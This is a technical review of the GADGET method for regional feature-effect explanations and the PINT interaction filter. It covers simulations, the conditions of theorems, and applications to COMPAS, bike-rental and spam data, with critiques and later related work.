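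*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) defends using PD to find regions. It argues that interactions raise the heterogeneity even when extrapolation biases the curves. It accepts that a split may fall on a feature correlated with the one that actually interacts, a limit it also attributes to REPID. The simulation partly supports this defence, because X1 does interact with X3. But a rule based on X1 would still mislead a reader, since the slope of X1 depends on the sign of X3. The argument also does not rule out that extrapolation creates heterogeneity where there is no interaction.

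ALE is the safer choice for strongly correlated features and flexible models, although its perfect score may be partly due to the replacement rule, which targets this kind of jump. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger and colleagues later searched for regions where dependence between features, as well as interactions, has little influence on the explanations.

### Interactions among three or more features

The 1/(k + 1) weights suggest that GADGET-SD will have trouble with interactions among many features. Herbinger and colleagues tested this with 1,000 observations of five independent features, where the slope of x₁ depends on the other four:

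| Region | Slope of x₁ |
|---|---|
| x₃ ≤ 0 and x₄ ≤ 0 | 4 |
| x₃ ≤ 0 and x₄ > 0 | 1 |
| x₃ > 0 and x₅ > 0 | −5 |
| x₃ > 0, x₅ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0 | −3 |
| x₃ > 0, x₅ ≤ 0 and x₂ > 0 | −1 |

The ideal tree splits first on x₃, then on x₄ in one region and x₅ in the other, and finally on x₂. They fitted a random forest and XGBoost, a boosted tree model, specifying the correct interactions for XGBoost. GADGET explained only x₁ and could split on the other four features. They set γ to 0.1 and repeated the experiment 30 times.

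Every version split first on x₃ in every run. For XGBoost, the later splits differed sharply:

| Version | Runs with second-level splits | Median number of regions |
|---|---|---|
| ALE | 93% | 7 |
| PD | 90% | 5 |
| SD with recalculation | 87% | 5 |
| SD without recalculation | 10% | 2 |

All second-level splits used the correct features. ALE tended to split too many times, producing up to 15 regions when five were enough. The random forest showed a similar but less regular pattern. PD made the two second-level splits in 63% and 73% of runs, compared with 3% and 13% for SD without recalculation.

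Recalculation matters because it can raise the weight of an interaction. The first split captures a two-way interaction between x₁ and x₃, which has a weight of ½. Half of the influence of x₄ and x₅ on the slope comes from three-way interactions that also involve x₃, and these have a weight of only ⅓. Once a region fixes the sign of x₃, they become two-way interactions, and recalculation raises their weight to ½.

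The size of the gap, however, depends on γ. If the model had learned the rule exactly, each second-level split would reduce the risk by 12.5% of the first split's reduction with PD, ALE or recalculated Shapley values, and by 8.7% without recalculation. The chosen γ of 0.1 lies between these values, so it blocks the splits only when Shapley values are not recalculated. With γ at 0.08, SD without recalculation would probably have made most of the same second-level splits.

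## Selecting interacting features, and results on real data

An analyst who does not know which features interact can put every feature in both S and Z. With p features, GADGET must then try every threshold on p split features and recompute the risks of p features of interest each time, so doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the computation. False splits also become more likely, because a flexible model fits some noise and individual effects therefore differ a little even for a feature without real interactions. With more split features to try, GADGET is more likely to find one that reduces this spread by chance.

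Herbinger and colleagues therefore first filter the features with permutation-based interaction detection (PINT). PINT selects one set of features for both S and Z, because a feature that interacts usually has a heterogeneous effect and also makes its partners' effects heterogeneous.

### Shuffling the target

PINT compares each feature's risk with the risks that arise when the features are unrelated to the target, because no fixed risk value separates real interactions from noise. It shuffles the target values among the observations, which breaks every link between features and target but leaves the features and their correlations unchanged. It then refits the model to the shuffled data, computes each feature's risk, and repeats the process s times.

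Each feature now has s risks from models that could only learn noise. PINT sorts them from smallest to largest and uses the one at position ⌈(s + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the feature's threshold, where α is the intended false detection rate. With s = 100 and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 96th smallest risk. A feature enters S and Z if its risk in the original model exceeds its threshold.

Shuffling feature j instead of the target would require a separate set of refits for every feature. It would also destroy the correlation between j and the other features, which can itself create false interactions. Even so, PINT is slow for models that take a long time to train. Herbinger and colleagues used s = 200 on real data, which means training the model 200 more times.

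### Why PINT is not a formal test

A statistical test of "feature j has no interactions" should be valid for every data distribution in which that statement is true, including those where j has a strong main effect or other features interact with each other. Shuffling simulates only the case in which no feature has any effect, so Herbinger and colleagues call PINT a procedure, not a test. Two theorems give conditions under which PINT behaves like a test.

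Theorem 7 concerns false detections. If feature j has no interactions in the true relationship, the probability that PINT selects it is at most α + ε, where

ε = max over t > 0 of [P(Rⱼ > t on the real data) − P(Rⱼ > t on shuffled data)].

The extra term is zero if the learner is no more likely to find a false interaction of j in the real data than in shuffled data. Herbinger and colleagues expect this to hold in most cases, because real effects make a learner less likely to fit false ones. A second reason is that shuffling turns everything the features explained into noise, so the shuffled data are noisier than the real data and the thresholds tend to be high. High thresholds guard against false detections, but they can also cause a weak interaction to be missed when other effects in the model are strong.

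By Theorem 8, the probability of missing a real interaction tends to zero as the data grow if the learner meets two conditions. Its predictions on shuffled data must converge everywhere to the mean of the target, and it must capture at least part of the interaction on the real data. A single decision tree grown until it exactly fits every training value fails the first condition because it always fits the noise.

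The R package *Interaction Difference Test for Prediction Models*, available on CRAN, provides a formal alternative. It compares the variance of partial dependence functions under the model's predictions with their variance under predictions that lack the interaction. The test relies on large-sample theory, so it needs no shuffling or refitting.

### How often PINT is right

To validate PINT, Herbinger and colleagues drew 500 observations of four independent features, with the outcome

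Y = β·x₁·x₂ + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. They raised β from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25, trained a support vector machine each time, and repeated every setting 1,000 times with α = 0.05. At β = 0, PINT selected each feature in about 5% of runs, as intended. As β grew, it detected x₁ and x₂ in nearly all runs, while false detections of x₃ and x₄ fell to zero. At β = 3, the interaction accounts for half of the variance of Y, so the shuffled data contain twice as much noise as the real data. This helps to explain why the false detection rate falls below 5%.

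A harder simulation has a feature that nearly copies another. Here, x₃ equals x₂ plus a little noise, with a correlation of about 0.9, and

Y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2·x₁·x₂.

Part of the interaction between x₁ and x₂ could appear in a model as one between x₁ and x₃. In 30 runs with 300 observations and 30 with 500, PINT never selected x₃ or the irrelevant x₄, and it missed x₁ or x₂ only in a few runs with ALE. Without PINT, GADGET split on x₃ in every setting and sometimes on x₄. The H-statistic would have been a poor filter, because it was above zero even for x₄ and has no natural cut-off.

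The trees became only slightly simpler. For PD with 300 observations, the median number of regions fell from 4 to 3, and the R² for x₂ fell from 0.84 to 0.80. With 500 observations, the median stayed at 4. PINT therefore helped in this simulation mainly by keeping misleading features out of the rules.

In further simulations, Herbinger and colleagues varied the correlation, the noise and the size of the interaction. With linear main effects, false detections never exceeded 5%. ALE missed weak interactions more often than PD and SD did, perhaps because its results depend on the width of its intervals. With curved main effects and a correlation of about 0.9, false detections exceeded 5%, especially for PD and strong interactions, probably because of extrapolation again.

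### A case where PINT fails

Herbinger and colleagues also constructed a failure. They set x₃ to exp(x₂) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the outcome to

Y = β·x₁·exp(x₂) + noise.

The feature x₃ is not in this formula. But the product x₁·x₃ gives almost the same values as x₁·exp(x₂) and is simpler to learn, so the support vector machine probably uses that product. Over 1,000 repetitions, PINT selected x₃ in more than the intended 5% of runs. Herbinger and colleagues plot the rates but do not report the exact values.

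In their appendix, they attribute the failure to a violation of the first condition of Theorem 8, but that condition concerns missed interactions. The ε in Theorem 7 explains the failure better, and they refer to this example when they discuss ε in the main text. A false interaction is easy to learn from the real data but not from the shuffled data.

As a description of the model, however, the result is correct if the model really does use x₁·x₃.

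### Three real data sets

Herbinger and colleagues applied PINT and then GADGET to three data sets, each time with α = 0.05.

| Data | Model | Features | Selected by PINT | Version | Regions | Total R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | support vector machine | 5 | 5 | PD | 4 | 0.86 |
| Bike rentals | random forest | 10 | 2 | ALE | 2 | 0.88 |
| Spam | random forest | 57 | 12 | PD | 5 | 0.67 |

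### Recidivism scores

COMPAS is a commercial system that rates how likely defendants in the United States are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica collected its ratings. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model on 3,373 defendants to predict whether COMPAS had rated their risk of violent reoffending as high or low. The features were age, number of prior crimes, severity of the charge, ethnicity (African-American or Caucasian) and gender.

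GADGET split first by age, at 32, and then by whether a defendant had more than four prior crimes. The predicted risk is high at around age 20. It drops quickly for defendants with few prior crimes and is low by age 32, but it declines slowly for those with more than four.

On average, the predicted risk is slightly higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants, and for women than for men. These gaps are larger in two of the four regions: defendants over 32 with more than four prior crimes, and younger defendants with fewer. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a bias that affects these groups most.

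The probability scale could also explain the difference between regions. In both regions, age and criminal record push the prediction in opposite directions, so the predicted probabilities are probably closer to 0.5. A feature that shifts everyone's log-odds equally changes probabilities near 0.5 more than those near 0 or 1. Repeating the analysis on log-odds would show how much of the difference remains.

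The exact regions also depend on the type of effect. With Shapley values, GADGET again split at age 32, but the second split separated defendants with more than two prior crimes from the rest. The R² was 0.87, almost the same as before. A 40-year-old with three prior crimes is therefore in the region with few prior crimes in one analysis and in the region with many in the other, although both analyses explain the same model.

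The model imitates COMPAS's ratings with five features, so the results reveal nothing about how the commercial system itself calculates them.

### Bike rentals

The second model predicts hourly bike rentals in Washington's Capital Bikeshare system in 2011 and 2012. Herbinger and colleagues used ALE because season and temperature are correlated. PINT selected only the hour and whether the day was a working day. GADGET made one split, by working day. On working days, the curve for the hour peaks at rush hour and dips around noon, and on other days the pattern reverses.

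The R² of 0.88 overstates how well the two regions describe the effect of the hour. Working day was itself a feature of interest, and it is constant within each region, so the split automatically removed all of its heterogeneity. An example in mlr-org's *GADGET*, a newer R package, uses 1,000 hours from the same data and has temperature as a third feature. There, the split by working day removes 90% of the total heterogeneity but only 68% of the heterogeneity of the hour, so at least two thirds of the total must have come from working day itself. The COMPAS result may have a similar bias, since that tree also split on two of its own features of interest.

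Other researchers had included the interaction of temperature with hour and working day, so Herbinger and colleagues added temperature, even though PINT had rejected it. GADGET then also split the working days by temperature. This reduced the heterogeneity of the hour's effect by a further 15%, but the R² for temperature was only 0.03. They conclude that interactions can be asymmetric, and that an analyst may sometimes want to add split features based on subject knowledge.

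The practical advice is sound, but the result does not establish asymmetry. In the functional ANOVA decomposition, an interaction between hour and temperature is a single term that adds to the heterogeneity of both. GADGET never split by hour in this example, though that split would have reduced the heterogeneity that hour causes in the effect of temperature. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, a different model of bike rentals splits the temperature curve by hour, and temperature matters by day but barely at night. The forest in the GADGET paper also used the number of casual riders as a feature. Casual riders are part of the total it predicts, so this feature may have absorbed some of the influence of temperature.

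GADGET's R² is also computed on the same data used to find the regions. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger and colleagues instead found regions on a training set of bike rentals and measured the remaining disagreement between ICE and PD curves on a test set. This measure is close to what GADGET-PD minimises. Depending on the model, 26% to 30% of the disagreement remained after one level of splits, 10% to 12% after two, and 3% to 4% after three. For this data set, the regions therefore also reduced disagreement on new data.

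### Spam

The third data set contains 4,601 emails and 57 features, such as the frequency of certain words. The forest misclassified 4.8% of emails in cross-validation. With this many features, Herbinger and colleagues recommend first applying a filter that takes less computation than PINT. They computed each feature's risk once, plotted the risks in decreasing order, and cut the list after the last clear drop, which left 30 features. PINT then reduced these to 12.

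The filters reduce the number of pairs of split feature and feature of interest that GADGET has to consider from 3,249 to 144. However, PINT does not correct for the number of features it examines. If none of the 30 features had real interactions and each had a 5% chance of passing, an average of 1.5 would still pass.

GADGET split first on the frequency of dollar signs, which are typical of spam. Among emails with many dollar signs, the word "edu" strongly influences the prediction. Emails with few dollar signs and short runs of capital letters are mostly legitimate, but the words "remove" and "credit" make a spam prediction more likely. GADGET divided the emails with few dollar signs and longer runs of capitals into three more regions, by the frequency of "remove" and of exclamation marks.

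Herbinger and colleagues conclude that the filters reduce the number of plots to examine from 57 to 12. But those 12 plots contain 60 regional curves, and a third of the heterogeneity remains within the regions. The filters also remove features whose effect is the same for every email, even if that effect is large, so someone who wants to understand the whole model still needs the global plots of those features.

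### Equally good models can give different regions

Several models can predict about equally well while relying on different features or interactions. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. GADGET explains one fitted model, so it may find different regions for another model with the same accuracy. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it to future work.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* presents CALM, a prediction model that finds regions with GADGET's measure of heterogeneity but grows a separate tree for each feature. Its developers refitted CALM on five overlapping parts of each of 24 data sets, with 376 features in total. For 71% of the features, all five fits produced a tree with the same split features. When a rule recurred, its threshold usually changed very little.

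This figure makes the trees look more stable than they are, because "no split" counts as agreement. CALM considers splits only for features whose heterogeneity is at or above the median in their data set, so the refits agree almost automatically on many of the others. Every refit also used XGBoost, so the test does not show how regions differ between, say, a neural network and a random forest.

### Software and later work

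Herbinger released the original research code for GADGET and PINT in R. The newer package is from mlr-org, which develops machine learning software for R. It supports PD and ALE and does its main calculations in C++ for speed. Its documentation does not list Shapley values or PINT, and it has no official release.

In January 2026, the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) published *From Global to Regional Explanations*, an account of GADGET for a general audience. It uses the bike example and reports no new experiments. It expands PINT as "Permutation-based Interaction Test", although the GADGET paper does not call it a test.

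Christos Diou's group in Athens approached regional effects through ALE. *RHALE* (2023), by Vasilis Gkolemis, Diou and two colleagues, measures how much the local effects in an ALE plot differ, and automatically chooses wide intervals where the effect is nearly constant and narrow ones where it changes. This addresses the sensitivity to interval width that Herbinger and colleagues suspected in PINT's ALE results. *Regional effect plots for the interpretation of black box machine learning models* (Diou, 2024) describes how the group combined RHALE with Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio's splitting method. For models such as neural networks, the group's software can compute exact derivatives for all features at once. On bike data with 11 features, this took 1.4 seconds, versus 10.9 seconds for standard ALE.

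The Effector package implements these methods and builds a separate tree for each feature. It stores the individual effects and reuses them for every candidate split. In a test by Gkolemis and colleagues with 10,000 observations and five features, PD and ALE took less than 0.3 seconds to compute, and the search for regions added only one or two milliseconds. Shapley values were 10 to 100 times slower to compute. In their bike example, one global curve per feature explained 70.3% of the variance in the model's predictions, and regional curves for hour and temperature raised this to 90.2%.

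Later papers question two of GADGET's design choices. *FINCH* (2025), which presents a way to visualise the interactions behind a single prediction, points out that REPID and GADGET look for subgroups in the whole data set, not for the interactions that matter in one case. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* objects to sharing one tree across features. In that paper's bike model, humidity interacts with no other feature, but a shared tree would still split its curve by working day because the hour feature needs that split.

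CALM's results also indicate roughly how much a few regions can capture. With at most four curves per feature, CALM was never less accurate than an additive model without interactions on the 24 data sets. But a model with two-dimensional surfaces for pairs of features was more accurate than CALM on 11 of them and less accurate on only one.

However, the surfaces were harder to read. In a study, 25 participants correctly answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour with CALM's regional curves and 34% with the surfaces. All participants saw the two kinds of plot in the same order, so practice may have influenced the result.
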